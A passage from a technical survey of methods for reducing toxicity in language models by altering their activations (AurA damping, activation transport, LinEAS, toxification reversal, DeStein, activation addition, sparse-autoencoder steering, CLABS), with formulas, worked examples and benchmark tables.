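$$\alpha\,(w\cdot x+b)=(\alpha w)\cdot x+\alpha b$$

If a neuron has weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of 1, damping it to 40% changes the weights to 0.8, −0.4 and 0.2 and the constant to 0.4. Developers can save and distribute the altered model like any other, and it runs at the original speed. Unlike a prefix or a guide model, damping changes the base model's weights, but it requires no training.

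### Results on base models

Suau and colleagues tested seven base models on 5,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with the standard 25 continuations per prompt. They scored toxicity with an open classifier, which anyone can rerun later, instead of Perspective API. The classifier agreed fairly well with Perspective API but labelled fewer texts toxic. The table gives toxicity probability, with the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text in brackets. For zeroing, it shows the lowest toxicity achieved with a perplexity increase of less than 2.

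| Model | Unmodified | Zeroing, best number of neurons | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 38.2% (29.07) | 34.8% (28.90) | 28.9% (28.11) |
| Falcon-7B | 38.2% (9.00) | 34.6% (8.99) | 18.0% (9.52) |
| Falcon-40B | 39.5% (7.39) | 38.9% (7.38) | 24.3% (7.63) |
| MPT-7B | 33.3% (5.98) | 29.0% (6.04) | 18.7% (6.32) |
| MPT-30B | 39.2% (5.72) | 34.1% (5.78) | 24.0% (5.98) |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.9% (5.98) | 13.1% (7.92) | 21.8% (7.96) |
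| Mistral 7B | 38.0% (6.24) | 10.3% (6.78) | 17.3% (6.96) |

AurA roughly halved toxicity in Falcon-7B and Mistral 7B and reduced it by about a quarter in GPT2-XL. It worked much better on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones. In Falcon-7B, toxicity probability fell from 28.6% to 8.7% on non-toxic prompts, but only from 73.7% to 52.2% on toxic ones.

Zeroing reduced toxicity more than AurA on Llama 2 and Mistral, and on Mistral it also raised perplexity less. However, it lowered scores more on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Llama 2's score fell from 49.0% to 31.8% with zeroing and to 46.4% with AurA. Mistral's fell from 59.3% to 52.8% with zeroing and to 56.7% with AurA.

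Suau and colleagues suspect that the two models behave differently because of their architecture. The models' feed-forward blocks multiply the outputs of two layers, and AurA damps neurons in both. If it reduces two paired outputs to 40% of their original values, their product falls to 16%. This might explain why Llama 2's perplexity rose by a third, but not why zeroing worked so well.

On GPT2-XL, AurA also did better than DExperts, which uses two guide models. DExperts lowered toxicity to 32.1% at a perplexity of 30.55, while AurA lowered it to 28.9% and slightly improved perplexity. The limit on perplexity probably made DExperts less effective. In Liu and colleagues' own test on GPT-2 Large, DExperts cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 52.0% to about 12%, but here the drop was only from 28.2% to 22.2%. The comparison shows that AurA is better when little loss of fluency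 is acceptable, but not which method can reduce toxicity further.

The neurons' scores and the classifier's training data both come from Jigsaw's labelled comments, so AurA may do better on this test than it would with independent labels. But human raters, who compared 100 pairs of continuations for each model, also found AurA's less toxic in 35% of comparisons and the original's less toxic in 14%. They found the original's more coherent with the prompt in 32% and AurA's in 14%. For Llama 2, the coherence figures were 50% and 7%, which fits its higher perplexity.

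Scores on some knowledge tests fell by more than the average. Falcon-7B's TriviaQA score dropped from 38.2% to 22.7% with AurA. Part of the drop comes from the marking, which counts "The Orioles come from Baltimore" as wrong if the expected answer is "Baltimore". When the researchers accepted longer answers that contained the original model's answer, the drop shrank from 15.5 points to about 9.

Later, *SGM* (2025) applied the same damping formula to multimodal models, but only to neurons above a chosen AUROC threshold.

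### Combining AurA with prefixes

Suau and colleagues also tested whether AurA works alongside prompting. They used Falcon-7B-instruct, an instruction-tuned model, so the results do not show how a base model would respond to the same prefixes. Falcon-7B-instruct's toxicity probability was 38.5% without intervention and 17.5% with AurA alone.

They tried eleven well-meant prefixes. The table shows five of them, shortened.

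| Prefix | Prefix alone | Prefix and AurA |
|---|---|---|
| Be positive and nice, use no negative words | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| Write like a peaceful, ethical and wise person | 26.1% | 13.1% |
| Avoid misogyny and gender bias | 35.4% | 19.9% |
| Avoid harmful, racist, sexist or toxic content | 38.9% | 20.2% |
| Be polite and respectful, do not write toxic or racist text | 40.4% | 17.3% |

Two prefixes did not reduce toxicity even in this instruction-tuned model. Toxicity rose from 38.5% to 38.9% with one, a change too small to be meaningful, and to 40.4% with the other, which is borderline significant for a test on 5,000 prompts. Adding AurA roughly halved toxicity in both cases.

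Prefixes that only describe the desired text seem to lead to less toxic output than prefixes that contain a prohibition. Averaging the published figures gives 28.3% toxicity for the five descriptive prefixes and 33.0% for the six with a prohibition. With AurA, the averages are 14.7% and 18.2%, so adding a prefix with a prohibition was no better on average than using AurA alone. The groups are small, the prefixes differ in other ways, and the prefix with the lowest toxicity without AurA was a prohibition, "Do not use negative words". Still, the pattern resembles the results with negative instructions in base models.

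AurA also counteracted most prefixes that asked for toxic text. With the prefix "Complete the text, but don't say anything nice:", it reduced the probability of toxicity from 68.4% to 27.2%. When the words "Giraffes are" followed this prefix, the unaltered model described giraffes as ugly and stupid, while the altered model described them as large, hoofed mammals. When the prefix asked for the style of a combative, unethical and foolish person, AurA reduced the probability only from 76.7% to 69.7%. Suau and colleagues suggest that the Jigsaw comments do not cover ideas such as foolishness, so AurA does not damp the neurons that represent them.

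### Moving activations instead of shrinking them

Damping pushes a neuron's output towards zero, but its output for harmless text may not be near zero. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) therefore map the values each activation takes on toxic text onto those it takes on non-toxic text, a method they call activation transport.

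For each activation, they take its average value in every toxic and every non-toxic sentence and sort both lists. They then find the straight line $T(a)=\omega a+\beta$ that best maps the sorted toxic values $a_i$ onto the sorted non-toxic values $b_i$. With $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for the averages of the two lists, least squares gives

$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\qquad\beta=\bar b-\omega\bar a$$

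Suppose an activation has the values 2, 4 and 6 in three toxic sentences and 2.5, 3 and 3.5 in three harmless ones. The line that maps the toxic values to the harmless ones is $T(a)=0.25a+2$. The next table applies three methods to these numbers, ignoring that AurA uses peak activations rather than averages.

| Method | New values for 2, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|
| AurA (AUROC 0.67, so α = 0.67) | 1.3, 2.7, 4.0 |
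| Adding the difference between the averages (−1) | 1, 3, 5 |
| Activation transport | 2.5, 3, 3.5 |

Only activation transport reproduces both the average and the spread of the harmless values. A strength between 0 and 1 determines how far each activation moves towards its new value. The researchers fit the maps layer by layer, with the earlier maps in place, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next. To reduce toxicity, they move only activations within the range they observed in toxic sentences. Like AurA's factors, the map can be merged into the weights of a preceding linear layer, but the range limit then no longer applies.

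They tested the base models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the share of continuations that are toxic, which is much lower than the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

| Model and method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unmodified | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| AurA | 2.12% | 14.18 | 53.0% |
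| Adding the difference | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| Activation transport | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, unmodified | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| AurA | 1.90% | 9.52 | 65.5% |
| Adding the difference | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| Activation transport | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

Activation transport reduced toxicity more than AurA did, particularly in Gemma 2, but lowered MMLU scores by one or two points. It did no better than adding the difference between the averages, so matching the spread as well seems to have made little difference to toxicity. The improvement also appears smaller when Llama 3 8B Instruct judges the text instead of the classifier. Toxic continuations by Gemma 2 fell from 13.4% to 4.1% according to Llama 3, a factor of about 3, compared with 7.5 according to the classifier.

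### Fitting all layers together

Activation transport fits each layer's map without considering its effects on later layers. LinEAS, which Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) present in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, uses the same kind of straight-line map but trains the maps for all layers together. It runs toxic sentences through the model with the maps in place and non-toxic ones through the unaltered model. Training then minimises the distance between the two sets of activations, summed over all layers. For each activation, the distance is the average squared difference between the sorted values:

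$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(T(a)_{(i)}-b_{(i)}\big)^2$$

The base model's weights stay fixed. Training used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences and took about nine minutes, compared with 16 seconds for activation transport.

The researchers also tried the prefix "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:". The table shows the share of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts and, in brackets, on TET, a harder set of 2,546 prompts.

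| Base model | Unmodified | Prefix | Activation transport | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (1.5B) | 3.00% (23.1%) | 4.07% (21.0%) | 1.50% (13.9%) | 1.07% (12.7%) |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 4.00% (13.4%) | 4.60% (12.3%) | 1.60% (7.8%) | 0.73% (4.0%) |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 4.30% (18.6%) | 4.20% (15.7%) | 2.23% (11.1%) | 2.30% (12.1%) |
| Qwen (7B) | 3.92% (25.2%) | 6.80% (21.2%) | 2.25% (16.0%) | 1.88% (15.4%) |

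The prefix raised toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts in three of the four models, though only the larger Qwen's increase was large compared with the variation between runs. On TET, it reduced toxicity slightly in all four. A request to avoid toxicity can therefore still increase it in newer base models, depending on the prompts that follow.

LinEAS was clearly better than activation transport on Gemma 2 and about equal to it on the other models. Its main advantage is that its results depend less on which layers it changes. When applied to DeepSeek's normalisation layers, activation transport raised toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 4.30% to 5.62%, while LinEAS lowered it to 2.30%. LinEAS can also learn to change only a small share of activations. In the larger Qwen model, changing about 1% of them reduced toxicity as much as changing all of them, with less damage to perplexity and MMLU scores.

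For comparison, the researchers trained small additions to the same models by reinforcement learning, using the test classifier's scores as the reward. LinEAS did almost as well on RealToxicityPrompts, but on TET the trained version of the larger Qwen was toxic 6.6% of the time, compared with 15.4% for LinEAS. Training on the test classifier is an unfair advantage, so the gap would probably be smaller with ordinary training.

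### Changing only the tokens that need it

AurA, activation transport and LinEAS all apply the same change to a recipe as to an insult. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, added a simple classifier to each layer to estimate how toxic the text looks at each token. The estimate $h$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the change:

$$a_{\text{new}}=(1-h)\,a+h\,T(a)$$

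If the map would move an activation from 4 to 3, the activation moves to 3.1 for a token with $h=0.9$ but only to 3.95 for a token with $h=0.05$. Harmless text therefore stays nearly unchanged, which allows a stronger map on the rest.

The researchers compared methods at the strength that gave the lowest toxicity on TET while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU by at most 3%. LinEAS alone reduced toxicity in Gemma 2 2B from 18.5% to 6.5%, and adding the classifiers reduced it to 2.3%. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, toxicity fell from 25.5% to 9.8% with LinEAS and to 4.0% with both. The classifiers added less in Qwen 2.5 7B, where LinEAS reduced toxicity from 29.4% to 15.6% and the combination reduced it to 12.8%.

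## Adding a direction to the model's activations

The basic form of activation steering takes the difference between the average activations for harmless and toxic text and adds it to the model's activations. In the activation transport experiments, this reduced toxicity about as much as the full method did. Variants differ mainly in where the difference comes from and when they add it.

### From two averages to a direction

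Run $m$ harmless texts and $n$ toxic texts through the model and record the activations $a$ at some layer. The steering direction is the difference between the averages, and the program adds a multiple of it while the model writes:

$$v=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}a(\text{harmless}_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a(\text{toxic}_j)\qquad a_{\text{new}}=a+\alpha v$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is high in hostile text and the second is high in text about football, and the toxic examples happen to mention football more often than the harmless ones. If the toxic average is (4, 3) and the harmless average is (1, 2), then $v$ is (−3, −1). Suppose the later layers produce an insult if the first activation is above 2, and text about football if the second is above 2.

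| Strength | Insult aimed at a referee, (4, 3) | Match report, (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | (2.5, 2.5), still an insult | (−0.5, 3.5), about football |
| α = 1 | (1, 2), harmless | (−2, 3), about football |
| α = 3 | (−5, 0), harmless | (−8, 1), no longer about football |

At $\alpha=3$, the harmless match report loses its subject. Its first activation is also far below any in the examples, so its effect on later layers is hard to predict. In a real model, $v$ has hundreds or thousands of components and includes every systematic difference between the two sets of texts, so the choice of examples matters a great deal.

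### Toxification reversal

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, get the direction from prefixes instead of example texts. Like PREADD, their method measures the effect of a toxic prefix on the model and then applies the opposite effect, but it makes this correction inside the attention layers instead of in the next-word probabilities.

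For every new token, the model first processes the text so far with two different prefixes. One is "The following text is abusive, harmful, negative, obscene, racist, rude and toxic:". The other announces text that is "kind, polite, positive, respectful and supportive". The program records what each attention head outputs at the last token and takes the difference, $\Delta=u^--u^+$, where $u^-$ comes from the toxic prefix and $u^+$ from the polite one. The model then processes the text again with no prefix, and the program changes each head's output $u$ to

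$$u_{\text{new}}=u-(1+\lVert\Delta\rVert)^{0.4}\,\big(1+\max(0,\cos(u,u_p))\big)^{0.6}\,\Delta$$

The first factor gives extra weight to heads whose output changes a lot with the choice of prefix. With that factor alone, a head with a difference of length 1 moves by 1.3, and a head with a difference of length 5 moves by 10.2, nearly eight times as far. The second factor is larger when the head's output resembles $u_p$, its output at the end of the toxic prefix. The program then rescales each layer's head outputs to their original combined length. This limits the damage to fluency because later layers receive activations of the usual size.

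Leong and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large on 7,785 non-toxic and 2,122 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations per prompt. They scored the continuations with a classifier they had trained to reproduce Perspective API's scores. The table gives toxicity probability, with perplexity measured with GPT-2 XL in brackets.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
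| GPT-2 Large alone | 38.2% (11.3) | 84.2% (11.9) |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 32.3% (13.2) | 80.6% (14.2) |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 20.3% (21.1) | 65.5% (23.3) |
| Toxification reversal | 17.5% (13.1) | 62.5% (13.8) |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 18.9% (19.7) | 57.0% (22.5) |
| DExperts | 10.0% (12.6) | 42.2% (13.6) |

Self-debiasing is the most informative comparison because it used the same toxic prefix as toxification reversal. At about the same perplexity, self-debiasing lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by 6 percentage points, while toxification reversal lowered it by 21. The prefix therefore seems to be more useful for changing the model's activations than for adjusting its output.

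DExperts scored better still, at slightly lower perplexity. Leong and colleagues suspect that the classifier underestimates DExperts' toxicity, because on inspection they found that it missed toxic content more often in DExperts' output. Three graduate students compared 50 pairs of continuations. They chose toxification reversal as less toxic in 19% of judgements and DExperts in 9%, and judged the rest ties. The sample was small, and agreement among the students was only fair.

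The polite prefix is useful even though polite prefixes can make base models more toxic. Comparing the toxic prefix with no prefix gave a toxicity probability of 15.2% at a perplexity of 15.8. Comparing it with the polite prefix, at a stronger setting, gave 15.8% at a perplexity of 13.7. Both prefixes comment on the tone of the text to come, so any effect of simply including such a comment, such as suggesting that the topic is touchy, should largely cancel out in the difference.

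Most of the reduction came from changing the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 Large. Leaving out the change in the lowest 16 of its 36 layers made little difference. The researchers also followed one prompt, "Put your hand in my face and I'm going to", through the model by reading its provisional predictions at each layer, as Rana did for forbidden words. In the unaltered model, 14 violent verbs had a combined probability of almost 100% at layer 24 and still had more than 20% at the end. With toxification reversal, their combined probability was close to zero from about layer 16, and one of the new continuations was "give you my full attention".

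*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that instructing a model to be more or less toxic shifts its activations in a similar direction to the corresponding steering vector. But the instructions in that study changed behaviour as intended. A negative instruction to OPT-6.7B may well shift its activations towards toxicity, but the study does not show this.

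The method can only suppress what the model associates with the prefix, so it will work less well on a small model that has learned little about the word "obscene". *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) uses several toxic prefixes instead of one, which should cover more kinds of toxicity.

### DeStein and larger models

Toxification reversal has to find its direction again for every token. In *DESTEIN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) instead compute a fixed direction in advance from pairs of texts. They had GPT-2 Large write 10,000 texts without a prompt and kept the 500 most toxic. GPT-4 then rewrote each one in a respectful tone with the same meaning. Because both versions have the same subject, a topic that is common among the toxic texts, such as football, doesn't skew the direction. They dropped pairs in which one version was much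 less probable than the other, because the difference might then reflect fluency rather than toxicity. They added a toxic or polite prefix to each remaining text and averaged the differences in activations between the two versions separately for each attention head.

They also trained a simple classifier on each head to tell the toxic texts from the harmless ones, and multiplied the head's direction by the classifier's accuracy. If $z$ is a head's direction and $p$ the accuracy, then

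$$u_{\text{new}}=u+p\,\alpha\,z$$

These weights made very little difference. In a test on 100 prompts, GPT-2 Large had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.203 with them and 0.207 without them, and its perplexity was the same. This may be because the formula gives even a head with no information about toxicity a weight of about 0.5, since a classifier that guesses is right half the time, while the best head gets at most 1. AurA, by contrast, does not change neurons that carry no information about toxicity.

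The source of the texts mattered much more. With pairs from an existing dataset instead of GPT-2's own output, expected maximum toxicity was 0.327, although perplexity was also lower. The location of the steering mattered too. Steering the feed-forward layers instead of the attention heads gave a toxicity of 0.404 and raised perplexity from 39 to 148. Choosing the right heads may also matter, even if finely graded weights do not. *Head Pursuit* (2025) found that reversing the output of selected heads in Mistral made its text less toxic, while reversing random heads left toxicity unchanged or raised it. *CausalDetox* (2026) selects heads by estimating whether each is both necessary and sufficient for toxic output, a stricter criterion than a classifier's accuracy.

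Li and colleagues compared DeStein with toxification reversal and with Dekoninck and colleagues' language model arithmetic on three larger base models, using 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic prompts. The table gives toxicity probability, with perplexity in brackets. Li and colleagues did not compare perplexity for language model arithmetic because that method used different decoding.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B | MPT-7B |
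|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 55.0% (17.7) | 66.1% (16.1) | 50.0% (14.0) |
| Toxification reversal | 31.8% (84.0) | 55.4% (75.0) | 25.0% (84.7) |
| Language model arithmetic | 39.0% | 46.8% | 33.0% |
| DeStein | 17.0% (29.2) | 38.2% (33.3) | 15.7% (17.7) |

Both steering methods reduced toxicity in OPT-6.7B, the model that became more toxic after a negative instruction. But toxification reversal made perplexity four to six times as high in all three models, so it lost the main advantage it had on GPT-2 Large. Perhaps a setting that suits GPT-2 Large is too strong for models with larger activations. DeStein also raised perplexity in every model, roughly doubling it in OPT-6.7B.

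Results for rival methods may depend on who tests them. DExperts raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity by 27% in Liu and colleagues' original test, by 11% in Leong and colleagues' test and by 173% in the DeStein paper. The three teams used different prompts, but the range is very wide, and DeStein's lead in fluency could be partly due to unfavourable settings for the other methods.

DeStein's speed advantage is easier to trust because it follows from the design. DeStein increased the time GPT-2 Large took to write continuations for 100 prompts by 14%, compared with 73% for toxification reversal and 246% for DExperts. On Llama 2 13B, DeStein reduced toxicity probability from 56% to 19%, while further training on harmless text reduced it only to 44%. Both methods lowered the MMLU score from 55.7% to 53.0%.

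### Activation addition

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) computed a steering direction without a dataset, using only the words "Love" and "Hate". The method, activation addition, runs each word through the model, subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" at a chosen layer, multiplies the difference by a strength and adds the result to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when this direction was added.

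Adding a direction can affect the model differently from putting a word such as "love" in the prompt. Turner and colleagues compared the two methods using a direction for weddings and the word "weddings". They measured GPT-2 XL's perplexity on sentences from the web and divided it by the unaltered model's. On sentences from documents about weddings, both methods helped about equally, with ratios of 0.875 for steering and 0.890 for putting the word before the sentence. On other sentences, the extra word raised perplexity (1.132), while steering at the strength tested left it nearly unchanged (0.994).

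Adding the love-minus-hate direction reduced mean toxicity on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT-6.7B and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3 8B. On OPT-6.7B, activation addition had the lowest toxicity of all the methods compared, which included prompting, FUDGE and PREADD. The figures for those three methods come from Pei and colleagues.

But the two experiments sampled text differently. Turner and colleagues used a low nucleus threshold of 0.3 and penalised repetition. Pei and colleagues mostly sampled from the full distribution, and the same model scored 0.152 there without any intervention. (The table also lists FUDGE under GPT-2, although Pei and colleagues ran it on OPT-6.7B.) It is fairer to compare each method with the unmodified model from its own experiment.

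| Method on OPT-6.7B | Unmodified | With the method | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative instruction | 0.152 | 0.200 | +32% |
| PREADD, static prefix | 0.152 | 0.134 | −12% |
| FUDGE | 0.152 | 0.128 | −16% |
| Activation addition | 0.134 | 0.112 | −16% |
| PREADD, dynamic prefix | 0.152 | 0.122 | −20% |

By this measure, activation addition is about as good as FUDGE and slightly worse than the better version of PREADD. Its low perplexity, 13.8 compared with 56.6 for PREADD, also comes mostly from the sampling. Activation addition raised perplexity by 55% from the unmodified model's 8.9, while PREADD raised it by 13% from 49.9. These percentages are only a rough guide, since an intervention may have a different effect when the model samples only its most likely words. Sampling doesn't explain activation addition's advantage over the negative instruction, because the instruction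 increased toxicity.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A difference between two averages, or two words, may contain much besides toxicity. A sparse autoencoder offers a way to look for a cleaner direction. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $x$ from a much longer list of features $h$, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$h=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,h+b_{\text{dec}}$$

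The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. Each feature has its own direction in the activations, given by a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and often seems to represent something recognisable, such as profanity.

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used published autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and the base version of Gemma 2 2B. They ran a string of profane and derogatory words through each autoencoder and identified the features active on the most words. After checking descriptions of these features by hand, they kept three to eight per layer.

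They then compared several interventions. Ablation sets a feature to zero. Constant steering subtracts the feature's direction at every token, multiplied by a strength and by the feature's highest value in the autoencoder's training data. Conditional steering subtracts it only when the feature is active, either across the whole text if any token activates the feature or only at the tokens that activate it. The models generated 20-token continuations of the 1,199 challenging prompts at temperature 0, and Detoxify scored them.

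In GPT-2 Small, ablation lowered mean toxicity by about 0.14. Constant steering with one feature at layer 5 brought it almost to zero at strengths of 2 and above, lower than any comparison method did, including a prompt and direct preference optimisation. However, GPT-4o-mini rated 250 continuations for fluency and classed nearly all of them as incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Much of the apparent success at high strength is therefore not useful.

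The size of the change may explain the collapse. If a profanity feature has a maximum activation of 40, constant steering at strength 1.5 moves every token by 60 along that direction, including tokens on which the feature is zero. Goyal and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5% of a toxicity feature's values were above zero, so constant steering moves almost every token far from its normal position. Ablation removes only the amount of the feature already present in each token.

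Conditional steering kept many more of GPT-2's continuations at least partly fluent than constant steering did. Steering the whole text reduced toxicity less than constant steering, and steering single tokens reduced it by 0.05 to 0.12 less than that. Correcting only the offending tokens does less, possibly because toxic text often follows from words that are not toxic themselves.

Base Gemma 2 2B was much more robust. Constant steering at the highest strength, 2.5, lowered its mean toxicity to 0.11 with little change in fluency, and conditional steering was nearly as effective. Goyal and colleagues do not know whether the model's size or its different kind of autoencoder accounts for this robustness. Steering with a larger autoencoder, which had 65,000 features instead of 16,000, left mean toxicity 0.062 higher on average, apparently because one broad toxicity feature had split into several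 narrow ones. Adding the narrow features' directions together reduced the gap to 0.01.

Scores on seven standard benchmarks hardly changed in either model, even at a steering strength that made GPT-2's writing incoherent. In those tests, the model mostly chooses between given answers, so they are a poor measure of whether it can still write coherently.

The researchers also tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, using the base model's autoencoders. Its mean toxicity was 0.31 without steering, and steering lowered this by 0.03–0.13 at layer 10 and by 0.06–0.19 at layer 20. With conditional steering of single tokens, the model could still explain the history of a swear word or why slurs are harmful, though it garbled some of the offensive words.

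### Prompts that respond differently

A direction that works on average can fail on a particular prompt or at a particular setting. Turner and colleagues publish some of their failures. A direction made from "Love" alone, without "Hate" as a contrast, did not stop GPT-2 XL from continuing "I hate you because" with abuse. A direction for weddings at a strength of 100 produced broken sentences. Their successful examples are also favourably selected, since each is the best of three pairs of continuations. Steering is less effective on toxic prompts than on innocuous ones. Toxification reversal cut GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability by more than half on non-toxic prompts but by only a quarter on toxic ones. Results also vary between models. *UniDetox* found that LM-Steer, which steers through a model's word embeddings, was less consistent across OPT, Falcon and Llama 2 than its own method, which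 trains the model further.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues give an example of both kinds of error, failing to act and acting unnecessarily. As a harmless stand-in for toxicity, they steered a model away from bananas and towards refusals, using 32 sentences of each kind. When they added the difference between the average activations at every token, the model still wrote about bananas after a prompt about a monkey that loves them. But it continued a fairy tale about an old man in the forest with a programming remark about creating "an instance of the 'User' class".

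With dynamically scaled steering, which uses classifiers to set the strength for each token, the model still wrote a fairy tale even at twice the overall strength. The other text no longer mentioned bananas, but mostly had nonsense about numbers and files in their place. When the direction was computed another way, the model wrote that the monkey ate cheese.

The classifiers improved LinEAS, and they also improve the simple difference between averages. The table shows the share of toxic continuations on TET, under the same perplexity and MMLU limits as in the LinEAS comparison. CAST, an earlier method, either steers an input or leaves it unchanged.

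| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Difference between averages | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| The same, dynamically scaled | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

Deciding when to steer helped in all three models, but CAST's yes-or-no decision did far worse than uniform steering on Gemma 2. The graded version is safer in this respect because if a layer's classifier cannot detect toxicity, its estimates stay near 0.5 and every token gets about half the usual steering.

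Scaling a direction cannot correct it if it is wrong for a particular text. Toxification reversal adapts the direction by computing a new one for each token from the text so far. But on the larger models in the DeStein tests, the fixed direction gave less toxic and more fluent text.

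## Prompts and steering compared on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Steering methods are usually compared only with a short prompt, such as "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:", and a weak prompt makes steering look good. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) instead compares activation steering with a safety prompt refined over several rounds, using two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering reduced toxicity more than the prompt did, as long as it changed more than a minimal share of the tokens. This is the opposite of the result from the main benchmark of instruction-tuned models.

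### The prompt and the direction

The prompt, about 120 words long, describes a "safety-first language model" committed to respectful content and forbids eight kinds of text, including hateful, profane and violent text. Four rules require the model to write a continuation, turn toxic openings in a constructive direction, avoid slurs and threats, and stay suitable for children. The prompt ends with a request for a continuation. Eshraghi and colleagues began with simple instructions such as "Do not generate toxic content" and kept the version that gave the lowest toxicity on a separate set of prompts while the text stayed coherent. A list of forbidden content could easily have backfired, as the negative instruction did with OPT-6.7B.

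The steering direction comes from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers ran 200 very toxic and 200 harmless texts through it and calculated how much more active each feature $i$ was, on average, in the toxic ones. They then added up the directions $w_i$ of the ten features with the largest differences and scaled the sum to length 1:

$$v=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{top 10}}w_i}{\lVert\sum_{i\in\text{top 10}}w_i\rVert}$$

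They subtracted this direction only at the 16th layer, with a strength $\alpha$ of 35 for Gemma and 4 for Llama, the largest values that kept the text fluent on separate prompts. So the researchers had tuned both the prompt and the steering. However, they built the steering direction from texts in RealToxicityPrompts, the dataset they also used for testing (with different examples), while the prompt contains no examples.

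To protect fluency, the program rescales the changed activations to their original length, keeps their component along $v$ between 0 and 40, and penalises repetition. Steering Gemma subtracts 35 from a token's toxic component, so a component of 50 falls to 15, ignoring the rescaling. A component of 20 would fall to −15, but the lower limit puts it at 0. For many tokens, steering therefore only removes the toxic component, much like ablation in Goyal and colleagues' experiments. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, a related paper on the same two models, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) found that these three corrections cut the perplexity of steered Gemma text from about 82 to 30.

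### Choosing which tokens to steer

Steering every token also changes many that are already harmless. Eshraghi and colleagues therefore limited the share of tokens that a method may steer and compared rules for choosing which ones. All the rules use the same steering direction and strength.

Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) measures each token's component along the toxic direction and steers the token if the component is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on separate prompts so that CFP steers the intended share of tokens. Because CFP evaluates each token separately, it cannot distinguish a single harsh word from a passage that has gradually become more toxic.

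Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) adds a memory. It converts each token's component into a harmlessness score $\hat s_t$, where 0 is typical and higher is more harmless, and compares the score with a target of 0.75. The shortfall $e_t$ and its running average $\bar e_t$ set the probability of steering:

$$e_t=0.75-\hat s_t\qquad \bar e_t=0.8\,\bar e_{t-1}+0.2\,e_t\qquad p_t=p_0+e_t+0.2\,\bar e_t$$

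Values of $p_t$ below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. The constant $p_0$ keeps the overall share of steered tokens within the budget.

Suppose $p_0$ is −0.4 and the current token has a typical score of 0, which is a shortfall of 0.75. If the text has been on target, with a running average of 0, the new average is 0.15 and the probability of steering is 0.38. If the text has been drifting, with a running average of 1.5, the new average is 1.35 and the probability is 0.62. The same token is therefore more likely to be steered when the text before it has drifted. This feedback can overshoot and oscillate, but the researchers prove that it settles for a range of settings, assuming that steering has a linear effect on the next token's score.

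### How far toxicity fell

The models continued toxic prompts for up to 128 tokens at a temperature of 0.1, and a classifier scored only the continuations. CFP and CLABS reduced toxicity more than any other rule with the same budget. Both also beat the safety prompt, except at the smallest budget, so the prompt evidently helped too.

The paper shows the prompt's effect in a chart without stating a number, but *A Coin Flip Per Token* allows a rough estimate. It used practically the same prompt and chose the tokens to steer at random. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

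| Share of tokens steered at random | Fall in mean toxicity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.122 |
| 30% | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0.237 |
| 70% | 0.252 |
| 90% | 0.263 |

Random steering was reducing toxicity more than the prompt by the time it was applied to about half of the tokens, so the prompt can't have lowered Gemma's mean toxicity by more than about 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1. The prompt may have worked nearly as well as steering half of the tokens, or much worse.

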